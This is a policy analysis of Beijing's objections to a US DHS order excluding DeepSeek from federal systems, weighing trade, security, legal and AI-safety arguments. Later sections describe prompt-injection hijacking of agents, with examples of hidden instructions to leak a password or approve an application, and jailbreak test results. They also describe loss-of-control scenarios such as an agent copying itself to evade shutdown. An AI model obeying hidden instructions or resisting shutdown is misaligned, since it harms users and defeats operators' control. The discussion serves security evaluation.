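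Wang's briefing is the best evidence of how Beijing saw the matter in September. Wang complained that "some forces" in the United States were overstretching national security, politicising trade, suppressing Chinese companies there and obstructing their market access. Washington "should treat Chinese companies fairly" (应当公平对待中国企业), Wang said, and the two sides should find a solution through talks. Wang also cited Xi's remark that stable trade relations require a longer list of cooperation and a shorter list of problems. Wang was describing a problem that remained unresolved after the summit. If Trump had promised to treat Chinese companies differently, Wang would have had good reason to announce it as a success.

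China's own conduct also suggests that the consensus left each government free to impose restrictions. Chan reports that Beijing proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models in the week before DHS disclosed the ban. The comparison with the ban is imperfect, because the ministry objects to discrimination against Chinese companies and an export control need not single out a foreign firm. But the proposal makes it hard to argue that the leaders had ruled out all new unilateral restrictions on AI.

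### What the dates do to the charge

The order is dated 24 July, about ten weeks after the May summit and 61 days before Xi arrived in Washington. DHS disclosed it 24 days after Xi left. Whether Washington disregarded the consensus therefore depends partly on whether the ministry objects to the order or to its disclosure, and on which meeting it means.

If the offence was issuing the order, the September results are irrelevant, because Mullin issued it in July, two months before Trump and Xi agreed to them. Some reporting dates the order even earlier, to 26 June. The ministry would have to rely on the October 2025 truce or the May formula instead. The known commitments in the truce cover tariffs, minerals, drugs and named trade measures, while the May formula covers fairness and reciprocity in general terms. Issuing the order might have been a poor way to honour that formula, but it broke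 no specific promise that either government has published.

The ministry may instead object that Washington published the order and kept it in force after the September summit. Both acts followed the latest consensus, so the dates fit this objection. Publication harmed DeepSeek in a way that a private instruction to agencies had not, because customers, investors and other governments could now read that DHS considered its products a risk. Keeping the order in force was also a choice, since the secretary must review it every year and could presumably have withdrawn it after the summit if the White House had wanted to make a gesture towards Beijing.

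Even so, an agreement does not normally cancel earlier measures that it leaves out. In 2025 the two governments named the measures they would suspend or end. In September they left many restrictions in place, including the American controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines, which Chan describes as still in force in October. China knew about those controls when it announced its eight results. The same consensus is unlikely to have included an unstated requirement that Washington drop an order against a single company.

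The ministry could have made a better complaint based on these dates. The order was in force throughout the summit, but the public did not know about it. If Beijing did not know either, Xi's negotiators spent three days discussing fairness and AI with a government that had already excluded China's best-known AI company from its civilian agencies, and they lost the chance to raise the matter while the leaders were in the same room. Beijing could then fairly criticise Washington for a lack of candour, although no published commitment required Washington to give notice. That criticism would also depend on whether Beijing and Trump's negotiators knew about the order, which neither government has disclosed.

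The ministry's other appeal, that Washington should now carry out the consensus, is stronger because it does not depend on a past breach. Both governments had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, which include any risk from running a Chinese model on government computers. American officials could discuss that without withdrawing the order. But the published clauses do not oblige them to negotiate over a particular company or to suspend a restriction during talks.

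The dispute does not seem to have stopped the AI dialogue between the two countries. On 11 November, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced its launch.

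## The charge of overstretching national security

Both ministries accused Washington of overstretching national security. This complaint does not depend on anything Trump and Xi agreed, and Chinese officials had been raising it over restrictions on DeepSeek since February 2025.

### Three accusations

The ministries combined several accusations that need different evidence.

- A government overstretches national security when it invokes security for a measure that security does not justify. The Chinese verb, 泛化, literally means to generalise, and English versions also use "overextension" and "overgeneralization". Anyone who makes this accusation accepts that governments may protect themselves against real threats. The dispute is about how far they may go.
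- A government politicises technology and trade when it decides a technical or commercial question for political reasons. The Commerce Ministry's related word, "instrumentalising", means using technology and trade as tools against a rival. Both words concern motive.
- A government discriminates when it treats Chinese companies worse than comparable companies from elsewhere. The evidence for this lies in how it has treated the others.

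One accusation can be true while the others are false. Suppose DHS found the same dangerous flaw in a Chinese app and a French one, and banned only the Chinese app. The ban would be discriminatory, but the danger would be real. If DHS banned every chatbot, including American ones, on a vague suspicion, it would overstretch security without discriminating. If it had good reason to ban an app but held the ban back to use in a trade negotiation, it would politicise a justified measure.

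Mao accused Washington of overstretching and politicising. Only the Commerce Ministry added discrimination.

### Earlier replies about DeepSeek

China was making this charge before DeepSeek was founded. In February 2023 the White House gave federal agencies 30 days to remove the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from government devices. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that the United States was overstretching the concept of national security and abusing state power to suppress foreign companies. Two years later the ministry began to use similar language about DeepSeek.

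| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2025 | Guo Jiakun | Restrictions in South Korea and elsewhere | Opposes overstretching and politicising, and denies that China demands illegal data collection |
| 10 February 2025 | Guo Jiakun | Worldwide attention to DeepSeek | Opposes overstretching, politicising and ideological dividing lines, and promotes open-source AI |
| 10 March 2025 | Mao Ning | Reports that the White House was considering a ban on government devices | Opposes overstretching and politicising |
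| 18 March 2025 | Mao Ning | A report that the US Department of Commerce had banned DeepSeek on its devices | Opposes overstretching and politicising |
| 20 October 2026 | Mao Ning | The DHS order | Opposes overstretching and politicising |

Mo's *China vows to safeguard companies amid potential DeepSeek ban* (2025) and CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025) report replies Mao gave in March 2025 that are almost identical to the one about the DHS order. All three include a promise to protect Chinese companies. Mao gave the same answer to a possible ban, a ban in one department and a ban throughout the civilian government. Nothing in this stock answer suggests that the ministry had considered the reasons for the order, though the answer could still be correct.

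Guo gave a more substantive reply on 6 February 2025, saying that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never would, according to Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally*. The question was about restrictions in South Korea, Italy, Australia, the United States, India and Japan, according to MLex's *China denies data requests amid global restrictions on AI model DeepSeek* (2025). Guo's denial does not address DHS's worry that the Chinese government can obtain data legally, under Chinese law. In October 2026 neither ministry repeated the denial, and the Commerce Ministry cited China's data protection laws instead.

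On 10 February, Guo answered a friendlier question, about the attention DeepSeek had drawn for its performance and low costs. Guo presented China as a supporter of open-source AI that helps developing countries, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025). The reply still included the complaint about national security.

Beijing used different language about Taiwan, which had banned DeepSeek in government agencies and public schools. On 12 February 2025 Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for the mainland's Taiwan Affairs Office, called the ban absurd and anti-intellectual, according to Xinhua's *Beijing says Taiwan's ban on DeepSeek anti-intellectual, absurd* (2025). Beijing considers Taiwan part of China, so it probably did not want to imply that Taiwan has its own national security.

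The Commerce Ministry's answer of October 2026 goes well beyond the formula. It alleges discrimination, demands that Washington revoke a restriction and appeals to a consensus between leaders, none of which appears in reports of the Foreign Ministry's replies in 2025. But the Commerce Ministry's complaint about abuse of administrative power closely resembles what Mao said about TikTok.

### An employee who uses the app

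The ministry did not say what makes a security measure overstretched. The term could reasonably apply to a measure that addresses no real risk, reaches much further than the risk, or uses security as a cover for a commercial aim. Whether the DeepSeek order meets any of these conditions depends partly on how people use the technology.

Suppose an official at a civilian agency asks DeepSeek's app to summarize a list of benefit applicants. The names go to DeepSeek's servers in China, where, according to DHS, the law gives the government broad access to private companies' systems. The government could therefore obtain the names without hacking, even if DeepSeek intended no harm. This risk exists even though DHS reported no breach resulting from it.

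Johnson notes that some of Mullin's concerns, such as mass data collection, could apply to American models too. But Washington can investigate an American company that mishandles government data and take it to court. It has far less power over a company in Hangzhou than Beijing does. A government protecting its own records therefore has good reason to treat DeepSeek differently from an American chatbot.

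Governments less involved in the rivalry between the United States and China have reached similar conclusions. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 on privacy grounds, after the company gave answers about its use of data that the authority considered inadequate. Several of the other governments that restricted DeepSeek are American allies. Their agreement does not show how large the risk is, but it makes the concern hard to dismiss as an American invention. The order does not overstretch national security by banning the app in government offices.

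### A contractor who runs the model in the United States

If a contractor downloads a DeepSeek model, runs it on servers in Virginia with no connection to DeepSeek, and uses it to sort documents for the same agency, the applicants' names never leave the United States.

The order almost certainly bars a contractor from running the model for federal work, although the contractor could still run it for a bank. The FASCSA rule, published by GovInfo, does not require anyone to remove a product from a non-federal system, except to the extent that an order applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor.

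Of DHS's reasons, only the warning about malware or other flaws in the models applies to this contractor. In principle, someone could hide harmful code in the files that come with a model, or train the model to write insecure software in response to certain prompts. But DHS published little evidence that DeepSeek had done either. The only research it cites for the warning is about the iPhone app, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an article written by a language model. The article also reports that the order never uses the word "weights" and does not define "implementations". Bot Mutiny also mentions the iPhone study as the security research behind the order. Flaws in a phone app are not evidence of flaws in a model that runs on a server in Virginia without the app.

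DHS could have issued a narrower order that banned DeepSeek's app and online service but allowed agencies and contractors to run downloaded models on isolated machines after testing them. In the defence act of December 2025, Congress's rule for the intelligence agencies' systems covered only DeepSeek's application and its successors, but Congress told the Defense Department to exclude and remove any AI that DeepSeek had developed. FASCSA requires the Federal Acquisition Security Council to discuss in its recommendation which less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available. DHS reviewed the recommendation before it issued the order, but the recommendation does not appear to have been published, so outsiders cannot judge that discussion.

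There are practical arguments for the wider ban. An agency often cannot tell whether a vendor's product runs a local copy of a model or sends prompts to DeepSeek, and the vendor could switch between them in an update. A complete ban is easier to enforce, and agencies with a strong case could ask for an exception. These arguments justify caution, but DHS did not make them in its summary of risks. The ministry's complaint is partly right because, on the published evidence, the ban on downloaded models goes beyond the risks that DHS documented.

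### Whether security was a cover

The Commerce Ministry also claimed that Washington suppresses Chinese companies in the name of national security. Some of the record supports this. In the 2025 truce, the United States suspended a security-related export rule for a year, which suggests that it will sometimes trade a security measure for economic concessions. In July 2026, the month Mullin's order is dated, the Commerce Ministry was protesting an American plan to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese AI companies, according to Global Times. The ban also helps American AI companies because it removes a cheap competitor from a very large customer.

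But the order would be a weak tool for suppressing DeepSeek. It leaves the private market open, and DeepSeek probably earned little from federal agencies, since its models are mostly free. A government that wanted to scare customers away would also have announced the ban in July, but DHS left it unpublished for almost three months. Officials may well have wanted to hold back Chinese AI, but the risk to government data is enough to explain most of what they did.

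Whether Washington politicised the decision is harder to determine, because cabinet secretaries are politicians and usually act for more than one reason. FASCSA limits their freedom somewhat by requiring review by an interagency council before they issue an order, but politics can still influence the outcome because the council's members work for the president.

### Whether the order discriminates

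The order discriminates in the everyday sense, because it singles out DeepSeek and several of the US government's reasons concern the company's location. But discrimination usually means treating comparable companies differently, so the charge depends on which companies are comparable to DeepSeek.

American AI companies' online services are not comparable to DeepSeek's, because they do not keep users' data under Beijing's jurisdiction. The difference is much smaller for downloaded models. Neither an American open-weight model nor a Chinese one sends data to anyone when it runs on an isolated server, so a buyer has to decide only how far to trust the company that trained it.

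The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, are closer comparisons because they also release open-weight models and are subject to the same Chinese laws as DeepSeek. Johnson reports that these models have also worried American security officials, yet DeepSeek's is the only Chinese model named in the order. State lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas were more consistent in early 2025, when they introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese AI models off state devices, according to Inside Global Tech.

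The ban covers only one company, which weakens the ministry's claim that Washington took measures against "Chinese AI companies" in general. This also creates a difficulty for DHS, because if the danger comes from Chinese law, it should apply to every company under that law. DHS may have begun with the best-known one, but its published reasons do not explain the choice.

Chinese companies are prominent among the targets of federal bans, but the US government has also excluded companies from other countries. GSA, which manages much of federal purchasing, lists a ban on Kaspersky's products among the restrictions still in its procurement rules. The same list includes Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, which covers telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies. Acronis, a Swiss firm, received even less explanation than DeepSeek, because its exclusion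 order gives no reason, according to National Law Review.

### The same law against an American company

In 2026 the Pentagon used FASCSA against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic had refused to relax contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that the company was a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one on 25 September (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

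Hegseth invoked two laws in separate letters, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers only defence systems and defines the risk as something an adversary might do. Section 4713 of title 41, part of FASCSA, refers to what "any person" might do. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the FASCSA designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

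The Anthropic ruling and the DeepSeek order rest on different parts of the same Act. The ruling rests on section 4713, which allows the head of an agency to exclude a supplier from that agency's own contracts. Mullin used sections 1321 to 1328, under which the council makes a recommendation and the secretary can bind all civilian agencies. As of March 2026, the government had issued no such order against Anthropic. But Trump had told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using the company's technology, and GSA had removed it from a major purchasing programme, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*.

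The case shows that Washington has also used this law against an American company. But Anthropic lost its contracts because of its terms and the limits it builds into Claude, both of which it could change, while DeepSeek was excluded because of Chinese law, which it cannot change. Anthropic complained that such a designation was "historically reserved for US adversaries", which fits Beijing's view that foreign companies are the usual targets.

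The Anthropic dispute gives Beijing better material for the charge of overstretching. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California ruled against the designation under the defence law. She found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic through an "empty invocation of national security", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). An American judge found that a cabinet member had done something very close to what the Commerce Ministry alleges. But her ruling concerned the Pentagon's quarrel with a domestic critic and is not evidence about DHS's reasons for banning DeepSeek.

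The appeals court's majority read "supply chain risk" broadly, holding that the government need not show bad intent. Anthropic had argued that the law was aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, and Judge Henderson agreed in a dissent. Under the majority's reading, DHS could exclude DeepSeek without showing that the company or the Chinese government planned any harm. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects that the court has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a potential way to pressure suppliers. Beijing could quote that criticism, although the ruling came two months after the date on the DeepSeek order.

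Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon could simply have declined to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court rejected Anthropic's claim of unfair procedure partly because the company had a chance to contest its exclusion. FASCSA gives similar rights to a company named in a council recommendation, including notice and 30 days to object. If the council followed the law, DeepSeek knew that an order was possible before Mullin issued it. It is unknown whether DeepSeek objected or told Beijing.

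### Trade rules on government purchasing

The Commerce Ministry asked Washington to respect "market rules" but did not name a treaty. World Trade Organization (WTO) law would give the ministry little help. WTO members generally may not treat foreign goods worse than domestic ones, but the main agreement on goods exempts what governments buy for their own use. The agreement on services has a similar exemption, which also lifts the duty to treat all foreign countries alike.

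Governments that want to open their purchasing to one another can join a separate treaty, the Government Procurement Agreement. Its members must treat each other's suppliers equally in the contracts it covers, which are generally those above a certain value. The United States is a member. China applied in December 2007 and made a revised offer in 2019, but by the end of 2025 it had not joined, because it and the members had not agreed on how much of its purchasing China would open.

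Without that agreement, the United States has no general duty to give Chinese suppliers equal access to federal contracts. To encourage more countries to join, Congress passed a rule in the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 that forbids agencies, with some exceptions, to buy products from countries outside the agreement for contracts that the agreement covers. Federal purchasing rules therefore disadvantaged Chinese goods, openly and for commercial reasons, long before DeepSeek existed.

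Membership might not have protected DeepSeek either, since the agreement has an exception for purchases that are indispensable for national security. A WTO panel considered a comparable exception in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. It left governments largely free to define their essential security interests, but required that a measure be a plausible way to protect them. A ban on DeepSeek's app in government offices would easily meet that requirement. The panel also required a war or other emergency in international relations, which Washington would find harder to show. But Washington probably does not need a security exception, because the WTO exempts government purchasing.

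The order may still be unfair in the sense the ministry intends, but "discriminatory" here is a political complaint and does not identify a broken trade rule.

### China's restrictions on foreign technology

China also keeps foreign technology out of sensitive systems on security grounds, and some of its restrictions reach much further than government offices.

- In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review. It told operators of critical information infrastructure, which includes networks in telecommunications, energy, transport and finance, to stop buying them. The agency spoke of "relatively serious" security problems but published no technical details.
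- In December 2023 a Chinese state testing centre published a list of "safe and reliable" (安全可靠) processors and operating systems for official buyers. All of them came from Chinese companies. The Financial Times reported in March 2024 that new purchasing guidelines would phase out Intel and AMD processors and Microsoft's Windows from government computers.
- In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed or cancel plans to buy them.
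- In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms.

Both Reuters reports relied on unnamed sources, but the Micron decision and the list of approved products are public. An American official could fairly reply to the Commerce Ministry that China also excludes American suppliers from sensitive systems without a proven breach, so if the US ban overstretches national security, China's restrictions do too. In the Micron case, Beijing gave less explanation than DHS did and restricted purchases by companies as well as by the state.

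Beijing could answer that its own inconsistency does not justify the American order. It could also point out that the United States acted first, by restricting Huawei and cutting off China's access to advanced chips before the Micron decision. Both points are sound, but they only show that each government has reason to complain about the other.

Beijing would have a stronger argument if it stressed how DeepSeek's models differ from foreign chips and closed software. Buyers of those products have to trust the supplier and often depend on it for updates, whereas anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without further contact with the company or China. DHS banned the downloadable models along with the app, although running them this way removes the main danger it described. Some risk remains, because nobody can yet inspect the billions of numbers in a model and rule out every hidden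 behaviour. The Commerce Ministry asked Washington to withdraw the whole order and never mentioned the downloadable models, for which its complaint is strongest.

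## The claim that Chinese AI is safe and controllable

Besides accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, the Commerce Ministry claimed that the Chinese government keeps the country's AI safe. If that is true of DeepSeek, DHS banned a product that posed little danger.

### Three claims and the evidence they need

The ministry's answer on DeepSeek contains three claims about safety, and each needs different evidence.

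| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The Chinese government ensures that AI is safe, controllable and reliable | Safety rules that the state enforces, and good results when outsiders test the models |
| The Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law protect networks and private data | Provisions that limit the state's own access to data, and cases in which someone has enforced them |
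| Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate | The findings of those countries' regulators and courts |

The ministry cited the two laws as its only evidence. It did not describe a test of any Chinese model or a case of a regulator punishing a company for breaking either law.

The claim about the government may also be less definite than it sounds in English. The verb 确保 ("ensure") appears in a list of policy verbs, between 秉持 ("uphold") and 推动 ("promote"), so the ministry may have been describing what the government aims to do. Few people would dispute that Beijing wants safe AI, but that aim does not address DHS's concern about what could happen to government data.

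The ministry added that users around the world welcome Chinese AI services. US government figures support this. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. But popularity is poor evidence of safety, because people choose a model mainly for its capability and price, and few can test whether it is secure.

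### Two meanings of "controllable"

The Chinese word 可控 ("controllable") can describe a computer system that its operator can secure. The operator knows what software is running and who can access the system, and can change it, disconnect it or switch it off. A federal agency has this kind of control over a downloaded DeepSeek model running on the agency's own isolated server, but not over DeepSeek's online service.

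The word can also describe AI that stays under human control, meaning it pursues the goals people give it and stops when they tell it to. Researchers call the opposite "loss of control". For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, might copy itself to another machine so that its operator could not switch it off.

A system can be controllable in one sense and not in the other. A chatbot in Hangzhou that always follows instructions is under human control, but an American agency still cannot secure the prompts its employees send to it. An agent that resisted shutdown would be out of human control even if all its servers were in Virginia.

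The risks DHS lists concern the security of systems and data and do not include a rogue AI. On 20 October the ministry did not explain in which sense it meant that Chinese AI is safe and controllable. If it meant that humans can control the AI, it was answering a charge DHS had not made.

The ministry also did not explain who controls the AI. American officials worry mainly that the Chinese state can access private companies' systems, so a guarantee from the same state about how those companies' AI behaves is unlikely to reassure them. The ministry's claim could still be true, because any government that regulates AI needs some power over the companies that make it, and checking a product for safety is different from reading its users' prompts. But to reassure American officials, the ministry would have had to make that distinction and explain what prevents Chinese officials from reading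 the prompts.

China has policies on loss of control over AI. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), China introduced a safety framework in 2024 that included preventing autonomous behaviour that could rival human control, and expanded it in 2025. The government is now turning those principles into rules for AI agents, and the rules are meant to leave decisions about an agent's actions with its user. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that researchers at Anthropic describe. These policies show that the ministry did not invent its concern with control to answer DHS, but not that DeepSeek's models meet the standards.

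### The export proposal of 16 October

Four days before it responded to the DeepSeek ban, the Commerce Ministry clearly used "controllable" to mean under human control. Together with the Ministry of Science and Technology, it proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power.

In a written answer about the proposal, the ministry gave "ensuring that AI technology is safe and controllable" (确保人工智能技术安全可控) as its first reason for listing the AI technologies. It wanted AI to remain "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). Its main example was AI that writes malicious code and then keeps altering it. The ministry warned that attackers could use such a system against power grids, defence networks or government computers, and that it could fall into the hands of groups that no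 state controls.

The proposal treats different kinds of AI exports differently.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Banned | AI that generates and alters malicious code; large models trained on core national data; high-performance agents built for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted, so that exporters need a licence | AI that helps to find security flaws; models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities; some designs for AI chips |
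| Restricted, but with an automatic licence | Releasing technology as open source; equipping computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| Not covered | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers; use of a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface |

The information on the banned models and agents comes from 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The size limit comes from Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026), and the information on chip designs comes from Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). A model's parameters include its weights, and the number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size.

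The ministry applies the controls only when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Suppose a bank in Singapore wants to use a restricted Chinese model. If the bank sends its prompts to the developer's computers in China, the controls do not apply, because the model stays in China. If the developer installs the model on the bank's own servers, the developer needs a licence. If the developer installs it in a cloud that the developer owns in Singapore, it can get a licence automatically, because the ministry considers the risk easier to contain.

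DeepSeek could probably carry on much as before. Its V4 Pro model has about 1.6 trillion parameters (周力, *从技术变革到全球治理*, 2026), below the 2 trillion limit. The capability limit might still apply to it, but DeepSeek has already published the model's weights, and the proposal exempts technology that is already public. That exemption should also cover the published weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which exceeds the parameter limit at 2.8 trillion. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also concludes that the rules could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad.

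Beijing wants to stop sensitive technology from leaving China, and its proposal exempts apps because they let foreigners use a model without obtaining it. DHS considers DeepSeek's app a serious danger because sensitive data can reach China through it. The proposal may make Chinese technology harder to misuse abroad, but it does not protect the prompts an American official types into the app.

The exemptions for open source also weaken the promise of human control. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall them or stop others from training away the model's safeguards. ChinaTechNews reports that experts have warned about such unauthorised changes. Chinese developers reply that open weights let cybersecurity teams inspect a model, modify it and use it for defence, according to The Straits Times. Both points are reasonable, and both show that control passes to whoever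 downloads the model. The Chinese government therefore cannot ensure that a downloaded model stays safe, though an American agency with competent engineers would benefit from having that control itself.

Safety was also only one of the proposal's purposes. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, told Global Times that updating the catalogue helps stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. AsiaOne, which carried a Reuters report, describes the proposal as part of the competition with Washington. Reuters had reported in July that officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to China's best models. A government can want both safety and a commercial advantage, but the ministry objects to this same mixture of motives in American policy.

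The new controls were still a draft when the ministry defended Chinese AI on 20 October. The joint announcement, 商务部 (2026), invited comments until 15 November. Only a temporary registration requirement took effect immediately. Before exporting a listed technology, companies had to tell the ministry who would receive it, in which country, for what use and for roughly how much money. Registration gives the government information about exports but does not make any model safer.

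### The warning in Qiushi

Less than four weeks after the ministry's answer, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a much less confident account of control in its 16 November issue. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026) says that the most advanced AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束的迹象). It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

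The essay also states that the abilities of advanced agents are hard to predict with traditional methods of evaluation, and that no single country's safety controls and emergency response can cope with risks that spread so quickly across borders. If both are true, the Chinese government cannot ensure by itself that AI remains controllable. The essay lists keeping AI under human control among the things that governments still need to do, and it introduces that goal with 确保, the same verb that the ministry used.

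The Qiushi essay does not identify the models that show these signs or describe what they did. It is more specific about ordinary security, mentioning automated attacks in 2026 on water and power systems in several cities, and flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. It does not name the developers of those models, so it provides no evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

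*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing AI down. It adds that some Chinese readers understand 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The passage was not a mistake, though, because Qiushi's website repeated it almost word for word on 27 November.

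The essay would not help American officials defend the DeepSeek ban, though they could quote it against the ministry. Its warning covers frontier models in general, so it applies to American systems at least as much as to Chinese ones, and removing one company's products from government offices would not address it. The essay also criticises "certain countries" for treating AI as a security matter and a tool, and calls for joint opposition to overstretching national security. Its author evidently saw no conflict between fearing a loss of control and objecting to American restrictions.

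### Chinese law and foreign law

Even if the two laws the ministry cited protect data from many dangers, DHS may still be right about the Chinese state's access to private companies' systems.

A country can forbid a company to sell its users' data, punish it for careless security and still allow the intelligence services to demand the same data. Rules on companies protect users from businesses and criminals, but protecting them from the state requires other safeguards, such as limits on the purposes for which officials may obtain data, independent review of their requests, and a way for the people affected to complain. The ministry gave only the titles of the two Chinese laws in its answer to DHS. If the laws provide such safeguards against the intelligence services, it could have cited the relevant articles.

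DHS also left its case incomplete. The DHS passages that Bot Mutiny quotes refer to China's legal system as a whole and do not name a statute or describe an instance in which officials used their powers on an AI company. Beijing could fairly ask for both, but DHS could act on the risk without proof of a past breach. The ministry did not deny that Chinese authorities have such powers.

The ministry's claim about obeying foreign laws is easier to test, because foreign regulators publish decisions. Italy's decision to block DeepSeek's app on privacy grounds is evidence against the claim, but one regulator's action against one company cannot settle it for a whole industry. The decision also has little bearing on a downloaded model that sends no personal data to DeepSeek.

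The American order is weaker evidence of lawbreaking. In its summary of risks, DHS does not accuse DeepSeek of violating American law, and FASCSA lets officials exclude a supplier even if it has not violated any. The separate American accusations of theft and distillation are more relevant.

A company with a clean record abroad might still face conflicting laws. Suppose DeepSeek held the names of American benefit applicants, American law required it to keep them confidential, and a Chinese agency lawfully ordered it to hand them over. DeepSeek could not obey both governments, and the Chinese government has far more power over its staff and property. The ministry's assurance would matter most in such a case, but the ministry did not explain which law a company should follow.

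### Evidence about the app and the online service

The published evidence on DeepSeek covers the phone app, the service on the company's servers, and the models themselves. A flaw in one does not imply a flaw in the others.

DHS's most specific technical evidence is the research on the iPhone app, including NowSecure's analysis. Virginia relied on similar material for its February 2025 ban. According to Digital Policy Alert, Virginia's order cited studies that found DeepSeek transmitted data without encryption, was vulnerable to jailbreaking and failed to block harmful prompts.

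Encryption scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. Without it, anyone who can intercept a phone's traffic, such as the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, may be able to read what the app sends. Missing encryption would be a serious fault in any app, especially one that government employees use. But it exposes data to any eavesdropper and does not suggest that DeepSeek built the app to spy for Beijing.

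These findings are also too old to show whether the current version of the app is safe. Virginia's order came more than 17 months before the DHS order, and a company can fix an app with a single update.

For the online service, DHS relied on DeepSeek's privacy policy and a report by a House select committee. A privacy policy is good evidence of what data a company allows itself to collect, but not of who later reads it. Outside researchers can observe data leaving a phone but cannot follow it through a server in China, so tests of the app cannot show whether Chinese officials have read users' prompts. That would require inspecting the servers and the government's requests, which the ministry did not offer to allow.

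### Evidence about the models

The best evidence about the models comes from CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4).

One set of tests measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as emails or web pages. For example, an agent asked to summarise an email might find an instruction to send the attacker the user's password. A secure agent ignores the instruction and finishes the summary. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated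 environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user words a request to get around a model's safeguards. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

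These results are strong evidence against the claim that the state ensures AI is safe and controllable. An agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is not under its operator's control, wherever its servers are. The results also strengthen the case for banning downloaded models. DHS relied on the iPhone research, although another part of the US government had published much better evidence.

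If the contractor in Virginia ran the downloaded model that sorts benefit applications on an isolated server, a hijacked model could not send the applicants' names to anyone outside. But isolation would not make the model's decisions trustworthy, because an applicant could hide an instruction in a form telling the model to approve it, and the model might obey.

CAISI's results still leave several questions open.

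- "12 times more likely" is a ratio. A rise from 1% to 12% and a rise from 5% to 60% would both fit it, and they would matter very differently to an agency.
- The tests compared DeepSeek with American models, and not with other Chinese ones. They cannot show that the weakness comes from being Chinese, since a developer anywhere may spend too little effort on security.
- CAISI found models that were easy to manipulate. It did not report hidden malware in them, and its results say nothing about where the app sends data or what Chinese officials can obtain.
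- CAISI has an official interest in the outcome. Its tasks include assessing the AI of America's adversaries, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

The last of these is a reason to check the results, which outsiders can do because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The ministry could have commissioned its own tests and released the figures, but it did not mention CAISI's findings in its answer.

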